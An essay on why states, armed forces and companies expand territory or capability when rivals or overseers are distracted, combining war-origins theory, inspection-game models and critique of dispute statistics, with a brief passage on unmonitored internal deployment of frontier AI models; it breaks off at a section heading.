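# Expanding capabilities, deployments or territory while rivals and overseers are occupied

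## What it means to expand while overseers are occupied

Opportunistic expansion is an increase in territory, capability or deployment that an actor makes, enlarges or speeds up because a rival or overseer is less able to notice or respond to it. The actor may be a state, an armed force or a company. "Overseer" here means anyone who could restrain the actor by noticing and responding, such as a rival state, a regulator, an inspectorate, a weapons-test office, a court, a legislature or the press. Most of the theory comes from political scientists who study why wars begin and have long asked whether states attack when their rivals are occupied elsewhere. Critics now accuse nuclear programmes, AI developers and the armed forces that buy AI of much the same opportunism.

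A charge of opportunism claims that a state expanded because its rivals or overseers were occupied, not merely while they were. A state that builds an airstrip on a disputed island while its neighbour holds an election may have drawn up the plans ten years earlier. The gap in monitoring may also explain only part of an expansion. If the state builds two runways when it would otherwise have built one, or builds in March what it had scheduled for October, the opportunistic part is the second runway or the seven-month head start. Measuring that part requires a baseline, which is the rate or level of activity one would expect if monitoring had not changed.

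### Territory, capability and deployment

Territorial expansion is the easiest of these to see. States now usually take territory by fait accompli, which means gaining something so quickly that the other side must accept the loss or make the sacrifices needed to reverse it. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for his book *Taking Territory*. According to the Dickey Center's notice of the book, *Dan Altman* (2026), states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, whereas challengers today more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war. Miscalculated faits accomplis have still set off many of the wars since 1945.

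Distraction can help a fait accompli, since a busy rival takes longer to respond, but neither requires the other. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, cites Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a fait accompli that was neither gradual nor coercive, a description that doesn't depend on anyone being distracted.

Capability means what the actor could do, and it grows with more centrifuges, a longer-range missile or a model trained with more computing power. Deployment means putting a capability to use, for instance by moving troops across a border or issuing a new weapon to regiments. A rival can often photograph a deployment, but AI deployments can be harder to observe because a developer can use a system entirely within its own offices.

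A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable in existence when it is released. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers, major models already spend months in internal use before release, and the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see what dangers they may pose. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR observed that many developers' safety policies, and its own past work, had concentrated on tests before public release. Car manufacturers run crash tests on a similar schedule,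 but the main danger from a car is to the customer, whereas an AI model could cause harm inside the company months before a pre-release test.

"Less able to notice" here means less able than before. If a regulator never had the right to look inside a company, and the company starts using a new model internally, the company may be expanding unseen, and that may be dangerous, but no reduction in monitoring prompted it.

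### How monitoring falls

An actor that expands gains if its rivals or overseers fail either to notice the expansion or to respond to it. In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that an attacker's ability to achieve surprise depends on the speed of both the attack and the target's warning, and that moving first gives no advantage if the defender sees the move and responds at once. Even a slow attack can succeed if the warning is slower. China took weeks to ready its attack on American forces in Korea in 1950, but the American warning took even longer.

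Monitoring can fall in four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Loss | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost attention | The overseer keeps its staff and access but is occupied with something else | A coastguard with all its boats and radar spends a month on a ferry disaster while a neighbour's dredgers start work on a reef |
| Lost capacity | The overseer has fewer people, less money or less expertise | A chemicals regulator loses three-quarters of its inspectors and visits each plant every four years instead of every year |
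| Lost access | The overseer can no longer enter sites or obtain data | A government cancels inspectors' visas, and they have to study an enrichment hall from satellite photographs of its roof |
| Lost publication | The overseer still looks but no longer tells the public what it finds | A weapons-test office goes on firing every new missile on its range but stops releasing its annual report |

A busy overseer may still see everything. The coastguard's radar keeps recording, and its officers can review the dredging day by day once the ferry inquiry ends, but by then they have lost the chance to object while the reef was intact. Lost capacity lasts longer because the regulator has to hire and train people before it can recover. Until then, it carries out fewer inspections, so each plant has a smaller, though not zero, chance of being discovered. Lost access can do permanent damage because nobody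 can go back and inspect the enrichment hall as it was last winter.

An overseer that stops publishing reports may still act. The test office can hold up a bad missile in private, so the manufacturer may be no freer than before. But the legislators and journalists who relied on the annual report are overseers too, and they can lose access to information when the office stops publishing it. An outsider cannot tell from the missing reports alone whether anyone has stopped monitoring.

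How much an actor gains from an occupied overseer also depends on what the actor fears. An actor that fears only exposure benefits from a testing office that publishes no findings. That silence is of little use to an actor that fears a veto and doesn't much mind bad press, but such an actor gains a lot when a regulator has too few staff to object.

### Who opened the gap

An actor that expands after monitoring falls may have exploited a gap that it did nothing to cause. Van Evera's examples include Stalin, who hurried to seize bases from Finland late in 1939 while war in the West tied Hitler down, and James Madison, who led the United States to war with Britain in 1812 partly because Napoleon was keeping British forces busy. Van Evera's qualifier "partly" is fair, because American grievances against Britain did not begin with Napoleon's campaigns, though the campaigns made 1812 a better time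 to fight over them.

An actor can also create the gap it exploits, as China did in Korea in 1950. In early October China openly warned the United States not to send troops into North Korea. By the middle of the month General Douglas MacArthur's advance had left his forces strung out and exposed, and Mao changed his plan from a positional defence to an ambush. Beijing fell almost silent. Chinese units fought briefly, then broke off on 7 November and disappeared. On 21 November they released 27 wounded American prisoners to suggest that their army was short of supplies and retreating. In mid-November MacArthur believed he faced 60,000 to 70,000 Chinese troops in Korea, but there were at least 260,000, and they attacked on 26 November.

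Israel did something similar before its attack on Egypt in June 1967. It sent soldiers on leave, and two days before the strike Defence Minister Moshe Dayan told the press that diplomacy must have a chance. Egyptian air force officers had expected to lose at most a fifth of their aircraft to a first strike, but they lost 254 of 385 combat aircraft on the first day. It is debatable whether either case counts as *expansion*, since China was answering an American advance and Israel feared an Arab attack, but both are strong examples of an actor deliberately making its rival less alert.

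Lulling a rival differs from shutting it out because the lulled rival, like MacArthur, does not know it has any reason for alarm. Inspectors expelled by a government also lose sight of what it is doing, but they know this at once and can raise the alarm about it.

Sometimes a third party removes the overseer so that the expansion can go faster. For example, a transport minister who wants driverless lorries on the motorways by spring might abolish the office that certifies them. The manufacturers would then put lorries on the road sooner, though they had deceived nobody and may not have asked for the change. Reduced monitoring would have caused the expansion, and the minister would have intended it. An investigator who searched only the manufacturers' files would find no plot and might wrongly conclude that the timing was chance. Governments are well placed to do this because they may both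 want the expansion and employ the overseer.

The remaining possibility, which tends to be underrated, is that the gap and the expansion merely coincide. Altman's 175 attempts at conquest over 107 years come to about five every three years. Large states are seldom free of elections, budget fights or wars elsewhere, so some of those attempts would fall while a rival was busy even if nobody had planned it. The Dickey Center reports that Altman traces many territorial grabs to image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers, which gives the idea some support. Those motives can lead to a grab without a distracted rival, though an ambitious officer may still wait for one.

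These relations can combine. An actor may find a small gap and widen it, or use one that a third party opened for somebody else's benefit.

### Windows and diversions

A window of opportunity is a limited period in which an action is easier or safer than before or after it. Writers on war pair it with the window of vulnerability, in which an actor moves because its own position is about to worsen. Van Evera defines the pair as a fading offensive opportunity and a growing defensive vulnerability, and he attributes both to states in relative decline. A single window can be both, as seems to have been the case when Stalin moved on Finland. Hitler was busy, and Stalin wanted the bases before Germany turned east.

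*パワー・シフト理論* ("Power Shift Theory"), a Japanese study, distinguishes two kinds of window. A declining state sees a window of vulnerability and may fight a preventive war, while a rising state sees a window of opportunity and may fight an opportunistic one. The study criticizes earlier research for concentrating on prevention and neglecting opportunism. Van Evera had argued that a rising state has good reason to wait because its position will improve with time, but the study argues that it will not wait if waiting would leave it worse off than using force. Van Evera's later lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, partly support this view by allowing that windows may also make rising states more aggressive, since they come to feel that greater power entitles them to higher status. The Japanese study's distinction is probably more useful for studying distracted overseers, because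 a rival's distraction can tempt an actor whose own power is not declining.

A state fights a preventive war because it fears that an adversary is rising and wants to stop the shift in power while it still can. Levy's *Preventive War* sums up this motive as "better now than later", and the specific dispute is secondary to it. Levy distinguishes prevention from pre-emption, in which a state expects an imminent attack and wants the advantage of striking first. A rough way to tell fear from opportunism is to ask whether the state would still act if its rival were not occupied. An opportunist would hold off, but a state that feared its own decline might well go ahead.

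Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how easily one can confuse a brief opportunity with distracted rivals. *Putin's Preventive War* attributes the decision to fear of a lasting shift in the balance of power if Ukraine joined NATO, and to a brief chance to prevent it. In this account, the chance was brief because the United States and NATO were giving Ukraine more training and arms, not because they were occupied elsewhere. The article assumes the theory of preventive war and uses it to interpret an incomplete record, so it does not test the theory, and it leaves room for historians to favor nationalist or imperialist ideology as the explanation.

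Either sort of window makes an actor hurry, sometimes to its own detriment. Moscow broke off talks and attacked before the Finns realised they faced war. Van Evera thinks Finland would probably have conceded enough to keep the peace if it had had more time. In 1812 Britain conceded the main American demand just as the war was starting. The window may also be imaginary. Van Evera describes windows in his lecture notes as "common in perception, rare in reality", and an actor that wrongly believes its overseer is distracted has the same reason to act as one that is right.

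In a diversionary war, a leader provokes a conflict abroad to distract his own public, whereas an opportunist exploits a distraction that already exists. The leader needs the public to notice the conflict, while the opportunist would usually prefer to avoid attention. *Diversionary War* describes the aim as stirring up nationalist feeling behind the regime, or simply taking people's minds off the government's failings. It recalls a press conference at which a reporter asked William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, whether he had seen *Wag the Dog*, a film in which a spin doctor fabricates a war to cover up a president's sex scandal. The evidence that leaders do this is weak. *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, a review of the research, calls the results "inconsistent and inconclusive" and adds that only the most spectacular crises, such as full-scale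 war, raise a leader's public support much.

A political scandal may tempt a government to start a dispute abroad as a diversion, and it may also tempt that government's rivals to act while it is busy. Finding that international disputes cluster around domestic turmoil therefore does little to show which of the two is happening until we know who started the disputes.

### The question to answer

Whether reduced monitoring leads an actor to expand depends on what the actor expects to gain by expanding and to lose if someone notices. It is harder for an outsider to tell whether reduced monitoring was the cause, and some common terms assume the answer. Levy prefers to treat prevention as a strategy, not a type of war, because the label "preventive war" combines a cause and its effect in one concept when most wars have several causes. He can think of no war for which the preventive motive was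 enough by itself. "Opportunistic expansion" has the same problem, since anyone who uses the term has already claimed to know why the actor moved. "Expansion during a monitoring gap" is a safer description until there is evidence that the gap caused the expansion.

Such evidence exists for Korea. Van Evera bases his case on China's abrupt switch from warnings to silence, which other theories struggle to explain. He also relies on Chinese records and the memoirs of the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, who wrote that he had feigned weakness to lure MacArthur forward. In November 1950, American officials had the silence and 27 returned prisoners as evidence, and they concluded that China would put up only token resistance.

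## When a busy or weakened overseer changes the decision to expand

An actor thinking of expanding has something to gain if nobody stops it and something to lose if the overseer does. Let g stand for the gain and L for the loss, which might be sanctions, a fine, a sunk ship or the cost of abandoning half-built works. If q is the probability that the overseer stops the expansion, the actor can expect (1 − q) × g − q × L from trying, and nothing from staying put. It does better by trying whenever

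q < g / (g + L)

If the gain g is 10 and the loss L is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%, so the actor expands only if it thinks the overseer's chance of stopping it is lower than that. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure g and L this precisely for a real government or company.

To stop an expansion, the overseer has to notice it, with probability d, and then respond in time, with probability a, so the probability that it does both is q = d × a. Suppose a coastguard has an 80% chance of spotting a neighbour's dredgers and, if it spots them, a 50% chance of getting ships to the reef before the neighbour turns it into an island. Then q is 0.40, twice the threshold, and the neighbour holds back. If a ferry disaster ties up the ships and a falls to 0.2, q drops to 0.16 and the neighbour starts dredging, even though the coastguard is as likely to spot the dredgers as before.

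| State of the overseer | d | a | q | What the actor expects from trying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −10 | Hold back |
| Somewhat busy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | −2 | Hold back |
| Very busy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | +2 | Expand |
| Short of staff to keep watch | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | +2.5 | Expand |

When the coastguard becomes somewhat busy, q falls by 0.16 and the neighbour still does nothing. After a further fall of half that size, the neighbour starts dredging. An overseer can therefore lose a good deal of control without consequence, then face a crisis after losing a little more. For the same reason, a neighbour's restraint during one distraction is poor evidence that it will hold back during the next.

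Lost attention mostly lowers *a* and lost access lowers *d*, while lost capacity can lower both. Lost publication lowers *q* only if the overseer relied on angry legislators or newspapers to compel the actor. The same threshold applies to a second runway if the neighbour would have built the first anyway.

### Short windows and long projects

The threshold assumes that an expansion is a single act, but most take months, and the overseer has a new chance to notice each month. Suppose it has a 10% chance of noticing in any month and always responds when it does. A six-month project goes unnoticed with probability 0.9^6, or about 0.53, so the overseer catches 47% of such projects. If the monthly chance falls to 3% for all six months, it catches only 17%. If the chance is 3% for the first two months and then returns to 10%, it catches 38%.

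With a threshold of 20%, the actor would start the six-month project if monitoring stayed weak throughout, but not if it were weak for only two months. A two-month project carries a 19% risk even under normal monitoring, so the actor would start it without a window. A four-month project carries a 34% risk normally and 24% if it starts with the window, so the actor would not start it in either case. The two-month window changes the decision only for the three-month project, by lowering its risk from 27% to 15%.

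An actor can fit a long project into a rival's short distraction by doing part of the work beforehand, where nobody is likely to look. Surveying the reef, hiring the dredgers and designing the runway might take three months of a six-month schedule, leaving three months of work that others could easily notice. An expansion can therefore be opportunistic even if it was planned before the distraction, since the actor may prepare for years and start only when its rival is occupied.

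If the actor takes a month to notice the opportunity and authorise the work, the three-month project runs for one month at a 3% risk and two months at 10%. The total risk rises to 21%, and the project is no longer worth starting.

### Why not wait, or ask?

Window theory tries to explain why an actor with a busy rival might neither use the rival's weakness to negotiate nor wait for a still better moment. *パワー・シフト理論* adds to Van Evera's case for patience in rising states by citing the political scientist Robert Powell's point that such states can expect better terms from later negotiations. The study allows that a rising state may still attack early if it is confident of winning quickly.

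A rival's distraction can also be a reason not to wait. A state may expect to be stronger in ten years, but its rival's army is abroad this year and will be home next year. Whether the state does better to wait or expand now depends on how much the rival's absence would help it.

Negotiation is harder to dismiss, because both sides could avoid losing lives and money by agreeing in advance on what a war would settle. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sets out the usual model of this puzzle, which Powell and James Fearon did much to develop. Two states divide a territory of size 1. If they fight, the challenger wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and both sides bear costs. The challenger accepts any share above p minus its own costs, and the rival concedes any share up to p plus its own costs. As long as war has some cost, both sides prefer some borders to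 fighting.

If p is 0.5 and the costs are 0.1 each, neither side gains by fighting over a border that gives the challenger between 0.4 and 0.6, so a border at 0.5 is safe. If the rival then sends half its army overseas, p rises to 0.75 and the acceptable range moves to between 0.65 and 0.85. The rival should be willing to hand over enough land to bring the challenger to 0.65. But when the army comes home, the range returns to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rival would rather fight than accept a border at 0.65. The challenger can foresee this in the spring, so a treaty signed then is worth little to it.

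This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once its position improves. Slantchev lists it as one of three reasons why states fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to war. Seizing the land can avoid this problem. If the challenger fortifies the strip, so that the rival would lose 0.2 instead of 0.1 in recovering it, the rival will tolerate a border as far out as 0.7, and the border at 0.65 will survive the army's return. According to War on the Rocks, Ahmer Tarar also traces the military fait accompli to a commitment problem, and Altman has found that faits accomplis win territory more successfully than coercion does.

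*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman's (2015) doctoral dissertation, describes the crises that follow as a challenger trying to take what it can without permission while an adversary tries to stop it with red lines. Most scholars had explained crises as contests in showing resolve, in which states gain ground by making credible threats. Distraction matters more in Altman's account, because a landing party may do better if the rival isn't paying attention, whereas a threat works only if the rival pays attention to it.

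Slantchev's list of reasons also includes uncertainty. Two states may disagree about which is stronger, and both may be optimistic enough to fight. A distraction gives them something else to disagree about, because the rival knows how fast it could bring its troops home and the challenger has to guess. If the challenger guesses wrong, it takes more than the rival will tolerate and can start the war it meant to avoid.

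### When the overseer adjusts

So far q has been a fixed number that the actor knows before it decides, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this assumption the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Unlike the weather, police respond to what drivers do, and they patrol more when drivers speed. When the police patrol, drivers slow down. The police then have less reason to patrol, so they leave and the drivers speed up again, which means that no fixed choice by either side is stable.

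The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side acts unpredictably at a rate that gives the other no reason to change. Suppose the actor's numbers are the same as above, and the overseer loses 1 by inspecting and 10 if an expansion goes uncaught. An inspection always catches an expansion in progress. If the actor expands 10% of the time, the overseer loses an average of 10 × 0.10 = 1 by skipping an inspection, the same as by making one. If the overseer inspects 20% of the time, the actor's expected gain from expanding is zero, the same as from holding back. That 20% is the same threshold as before, g/(g + L), but the overseer now chooses it.

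Suppose a legislature doubles the loss to 80. At the old inspection rate, expanding now loses the actor 8 on average, so it stops. The inspectors find nothing and turn to other work, and they can keep cutting visits until the rate reaches 10/90, or 11%, where expansion breaks even again. The actor then returns to expanding 10% of the time, because that rate depends on the overseer's payoffs, which the legislature has not changed. The heavier penalty has nearly halved inspections without reducing violations. Tsebelis proves that making lawful behaviour more attractive also lowers enforcement without changing the violation rate.

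If other emergencies raise the cost of an inspection from 1 to 3, the overseer becomes indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting only when the actor expands 30% of the time, so expansions triple. The inspection rate stays at 20% because it depends on the actor's gains and losses, which have not changed. An observer who counted inspections would therefore see no decline in monitoring and might look for another cause of the increase.

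Other researchers have disputed how generally the penalty result holds. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that it holds in some cases but not others. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. They might be linked, for example, if a tax office keeps the fines it collects, since a heavier fine then also makes an audit more worthwhile. In the example above, if the overseer earned 10 from every violation it caught, inspecting would be justified once the actor violated just 5% of the time.

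The adjustment also takes time. Tsebelis accepts that a heavier penalty will probably reduce violations in the short run, before the police notice and relax. *A system dynamics model for a mixed-strategy game between police and driver* reports that the equilibrium takes a very long time to appear in simulation, and advises players not to rely on it. That seems a good reason to keep the simple threshold for short windows. A coastguard dealing with a ferry disaster cannot retrain its crews or rethink its patrols in a month, so the neighbour can treat q as fixed. An agency that has lost half its staff for three years has time to adapt, as do the firms it inspects, so the inspection game is the better guide in that case.

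### Inspectors who run out of visits

An overseer may also be limited to a fixed number of inspections. Dresher (1962) studied this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In Dresher's model, the inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a fixed period or a series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The other side can count the visits, so it knows how many remain.

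von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution. For n periods, m inspections and a single intended violation, the violator's expected gain is

g × C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, b is L/g, and s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m. Over twelve months, with g at 10 and L at 40, the violator's expected gain is 2.2 if the inspector has three visits, 4.2 if it has two, 6.9 if it has one and 10 if it has none. Cutting the visits from three to one about triples the expected gain, even though the inspectorate still makes a surprise visit.

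An inspector with only one visit has to save it for the last month more often than one might expect. In this example, the best plan gives each of the first eleven months a one-in-sixteen chance of the visit and the last month a five-in-sixteen chance. If the inspector never saved the visit for the last month, a violator could wait until it had passed and then act without risk of inspection. Under this plan, a violator that waits has a five-in-sixteen chance of having no time left to act.

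The inspector does even better by committing in advance. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes an inspector who becomes the leader in the game by announcing a strategy and sticking to it. In the single-period game above, an overseer that commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time stops all violations, and its average loss falls from 1 to about 0.2. A heavier penalty also becomes useful, because it lowers the inspection rate the overseer must commit to.

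In von Stengel's version with many periods, the inspected party obeys while the inspector has visits left, then violates in every remaining period until it has all it wants. This works only if the inspector can commit to its plan, since an inspector facing a party that always obeys would rather not inspect. An inspectorate that deters everyone would report years of visits that found no violations, which can look like waste to a finance ministry. If the ministry cuts the inspection rate from 20% to 10%, the actor's risk falls below the threshold and expanding becomes worthwhile in every period.

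### Conditions for an opportunistic expansion

Reduced monitoring can change an actor's decision only if five other conditions hold at the time. These conditions follow from the threshold and the bargaining model.

1. The actor is dissatisfied. It must want something that it doesn't have and can't get more cheaply by asking. With q at 0.16 and L at 40, the gain has to be worth more than 7.6 to justify the risk. A neighbour that values the reef at 5 will leave it alone however busy the coastguard is.

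2. It is ready. The dredgers, troops or computers must be available when monitoring falls, because a month spent finding them can use up half of a two-month window.

3. The window is visible to it. What matters is the actor's estimate of q. Suppose the neighbour knows that q is 0.16 if the coastguard is really overstretched and 0.40 if the coastguard is only pretending. It needs to be more than five-sixths sure of the overstretch before it will move. Elections and wars are public, but an agency's unfilled posts may be known only to the firms that have stopped receiving visits.

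4. It can move fast. Enough of the exposed work has to fit inside the window to bring the total risk below the threshold, as with the three-month project above.

5. The gain is costly to reverse. If the coastguard has an even chance of clearing the reef when its ships return, the gain is worth only about 5 in advance, and the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.11. Some AI deployments are easy to undo in this sense and some aren't. A developer can withdraw a model from its own staff in an afternoon, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

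These conditions can partly substitute for one another. An actor that wants the reef badly enough will accept a slower project or a less certain window, because a larger gain, g, raises the threshold. At a gain of 40 the threshold is 0.50, and the neighbour would dredge even under normal monitoring. The most dissatisfied actors may therefore be poor examples of opportunism, because they would have expanded even if the overseer had not been distracted.

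A distraction matters most when the actor is moderately dissatisfied. With d at 0.8 and L at 40, a fall in a from 0.5 to 0.2 leads an actor to expand when it otherwise wouldn't if its gain lies between about 7.6 and 26.7. An actor with a smaller gain doesn't expand at either value of a, and one with a larger gain expands at both.

### Reasons to leave a window unused

Most windows of opportunity probably pass without an attack. *パワー・シフト理論* quotes the political scientist Dale Copeland's remark that decline is widespread in international relations, while major wars, and crises that might lead to them, are extremely rare. Copeland was writing about declining states, but much the same could be said of distracted ones, since governments are busy all the time and their neighbours mostly leave them alone.

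The simplest reason for restraint is that a busy overseer can punish the expansion later. A coastguard that couldn't stop the dredging in March can still respond in September through sanctions, a lawsuit or the seizure of fishing boats elsewhere. This penalty reduces the neighbour's gain even though the expansion succeeded. In the example with q at 0.16, an expected later penalty of 2.4 out of a gain of 10 is enough to make the window worthless. The argument is strong only when the overseer will still want to pursue the matter later, which a new government may not.

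Third parties may also act when the main overseer can't. If another coastal state has an independent 10% chance of answering in time, the overall chance of an answer rises from 0.20 to 0.28. That raises q to 0.224, which deters the neighbour again. Even a third party that does nothing about the reef may be alarmed enough to buy warships or join an alliance, and the neighbour will face those for much longer than the window lasted. Small expansions presumably cause less alarm than large ones, which gives an opportunist a reason to keep its expansions small.

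An actor may also prefer to leave its rival entangled. A war that drains the rival's army and treasury is useful to the neighbour, and trying to take the reef might persuade the rival to withdraw from the war. If a longer entanglement is worth 3 to the neighbour, the net gain from dredging falls to 7 and the threshold falls to 0.15, just under the 0.16 risk. The neighbour then does best to do nothing and stay quiet, though it might decide differently if it expected the war to end soon anyway.

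Overseers can also anticipate distractions and prepare for them. In slides published by NSI (2018), a research company, Altman argues that countering faits accomplis should depend more on deterrence and reversal than on defence. Credibly deterring an all-out attack does not necessarily deter a small grab, and announcing a clear policy is "no panacea". Altman often prefers a tripwire, a small force that could not win a battle but whose presence would draw its country into one, such as the garrison in West Berlin. In the model, a tripwire keeps *a* high even when headquarters is distracted, because the challenger cannot take the ground without fighting the troops on it.

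Altman warns that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation, and even a fait accompli. Allied troops may not be enough to deter a rival, and it may not be worth the risk to send American troops. A country that rushes a garrison to a disputed island before its own election has also expanded, and its neighbour may respond by doing the same.

A licensing rule can do a similar job for a regulator. If a driverless lorry may use the motorway unless an official objects, it can start running while the office is too busy to review it. If it needs approval first, a shortage of inspectors delays the manufacturer, who then has good reason to lobby for more inspectors or for an end to the rule.

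## What statistical studies find about timing

One well-timed invasion is weak evidence that states wait for distractions, because the state might have invaded anyway. Researchers therefore look at many periods and check whether actors moved more often when an overseer was busy than in the many periods when it was not.

Comparing busy periods with others is fair only if the overseer's attention is the only difference between them that matters. Wars rarely meet that standard, because they also change alliances, trade and the supply of weapons. Scheduled events that fill the news come closer. A football tournament, for example, has no other obvious bearing on a military campaign in Gaza.

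### Disputes while the United States is at war

Kim and James (2016), in *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry*, studied whether weaker states make more trouble when the United States is at war. They treat the United States as the hegemon, the dominant state that gains most from the existing international rules and defends them. In their theory, a country that dislikes those rules sees an American war as an opportunity.

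The outcome is the number of militarized interstate disputes that each country started in each year from 1946 to 2000. These disputes, as coded in a standard dataset, are threats, displays or uses of force by one state against another, ranging from a warning to a full-scale war. North Korea scores 2 for 1968, for example, because it attacked an American navy ship, the *Pueblo*, and sent special forces to assassinate South Korea's president.

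Kim and James recorded only whether the United States was involved in a war each year. To measure dissatisfaction, they compared each country's alliances with those of the United States on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). They also allowed for influences such as a country's distance from the United States, American unemployment and the arrival of a new president. Their main models use 7,333 observations, each covering one country in one year.

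An American war had no consistent effect by itself. In the first model its coefficient is −0.042 with a standard error of 0.074, so the true value could easily be zero. The coefficient on the interaction between war and alliance similarity, which measures how the effect of war changes as a country's alliances become more like America's, is −0.579 with a standard error of 0.205. The model works in logarithms, so a country with a similarity score of x starts

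exp(−0.042 − 0.579x)

times as many disputes in a year of American war as it otherwise would.

| Alliance similarity to the US | Disputes started in a US war year, relative to other years |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.71 |
| −0.5 | 1.28 |
| −0.3 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 0.96 |
| +0.5 | 0.72 |
| +1 | 0.54 |

The increase is statistically significant only for scores below −0.3, and the decrease only for scores above 0.2. Only 87 observations (1.2%) have scores below −0.3. The United States was at war in about 27% of country-years, so if those 87 are typical, only about 23 of them fall in American war years. The interaction has the same sign in all six versions of the model, but in two of them it is significant only at the 10% level.

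The raw counts in Kim and James's appendix suggest a different explanation. Kim and James divide the countries at a score of zero and count the country-years in which the country started at least one dispute.

| Alliance similarity to the US | US not at war | US at war |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero (satisfied) | 309 of 1,819 (17.0%) | 96 of 756 (12.7%) |
| Zero or below (dissatisfied) | 580 of 3,559 (16.3%) | 208 of 1,207 (17.2%) |

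Dissatisfied countries started disputes at almost the same rate whether or not the United States was at war. The difference was less than one percentage point, well within what chance could produce. Satisfied countries started disputes noticeably less often when the United States was at war. Kim and James point out that dissatisfied countries started disputes in 208 country-years of American war, compared with an expected 187. But the expected figure is based on the assumption that both groups behave alike during American wars, so dissatisfied countries would exceed it even if their own behavior hadn't changed and only satisfied countries had started fewer disputes.

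Friends of the United States might become less belligerent while it is at war. Kim and James expected them to support the American war or join it, and an ally that has sent troops abroad has fewer left for its own disputes. Washington may also put more pressure on its allies when it needs them. Neither explanation involves a state taking advantage of a distracted overseer.

This could affect the main result too. The model assumes that the effect of an American war changes at a steady rate along the whole scale. If restraint among America's friends lowers the estimate at one end, the estimate at the other end rises, even if the few countries there behaved much as usual. The 87 observations are too few to do much to prevent this. A model that estimated the effect for strongly dissatisfied countries separately would be a better test, although it would have wide margins of error.

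Kim and James also measured distraction on a continuous scale. Using a standard index of national capability, they subtracted the scores of America's current enemies and the potential challenger from America's own score. A war with a major power therefore counts as a bigger distraction than a war with a minor one. The interaction was again negative in six models and significant in five. But their plot of the effect showed that a large American advantage reduced the disputes started by friendly countries and made no difference to those started by dissatisfied ones. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, since dissatisfied countries are the ones that should respond when the advantage shrinks. Kim and James acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture how much the United States committed to each war.

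Countries also did not start disputes with the United States itself more often while it was at war. Of the 139 disputes that weaker states started with it, 33, or 24%, fell in American war years, which make up about 27% of the observations. Kim and James stress that four of the five disputes that reached the level of war did so while the United States was at war. But any dispute with the United States that becomes a war puts the United States at war, so the coding alone could produce most of that figure.

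The main outcome is more loosely connected to American attention because it counts disputes with any country, on the reasoning that attacking a neighbour upsets an order that the United States defends. A border clash in which the United States has no interest therefore counts as a challenge to it. The yes-or-no variable for American wars also treats a year with half a million American soldiers in Vietnam the same as a year with a war of a few weeks. It ignores the order of events within a year, so a dispute in January 1950 would count as having happened during the Korean War, which began that June. Countries that were fighting the United States further complicate the analysis, because they had hardly chosen a moment when it was busy with someone else, and even a few of them could matter among 87 observations.

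Kim and James also offer historical examples, such as the 1999 war between India and Pakistan over Kargil, a sector of Kashmir, which they attribute to American involvement in Kosovo. They give no evidence that Pakistan's leaders took Kosovo into account.

### When the rival itself is in trouble

The United States is a distant overseer for most of the world's quarrels, so a country thinking of attacking its neighbour presumably cares more about whether the neighbour is busy than whether the United States is. Sin (2017), in *While the enemy is preoccupied*, proposed a "distractionary theory" along these lines, about how external distraction affects how likely a state is to start a crisis with another.

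Few things distract a government more than civil war, and Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz (2008), in *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, found that states in civil wars are substantially more likely to get into militarized disputes with other states. This looks like good evidence of opportunism, but it also fits the theory of diversionary war.

But Gleditsch and colleagues found little evidence for either. They attribute most of the increase to states' efforts to affect the outcome of the civil war, such as when a neighbour sends troops to help the rebels or the government bombs rebel camps across the border. Such disputes are about the civil war itself, so the other state is not using it as cover for an unrelated ambition. They attribute a smaller part of the increase to fighting that spilled over by accident.

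Disputes are strongly associated with civil wars, and a researcher who only counted the disputes could easily have credited this to opportunism. Learning what the disputes were about changed the interpretation. Kim and James's data don't allow the same check, because a dispute counts the same whether the state started it over an old land claim or over the American war itself.

Some evidence also counts against the mechanism that Kim and James propose. They argue that an American war makes other states less certain who would win a fight, and that this uncertainty makes conflict more likely. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes research by Bas and Schub, who used the same kind of dispute data. They found that states started fewer conflicts when the international setting made the outcome of wars harder to predict, and concluded that uncertainty makes states cautious.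 They allowed for shared borders, rivalries and existing alliances, and found the same pattern in the total number of conflicts each year.

Kim and James base their measure of uncertainty on how power is distributed among states, so it does not test distraction directly. An occupied overseer might embolden a neighbour because it plainly cannot respond, even when there is little uncertainty. In that case, Kim and James's explanation for their result would be wrong.

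### Attacks timed to American news

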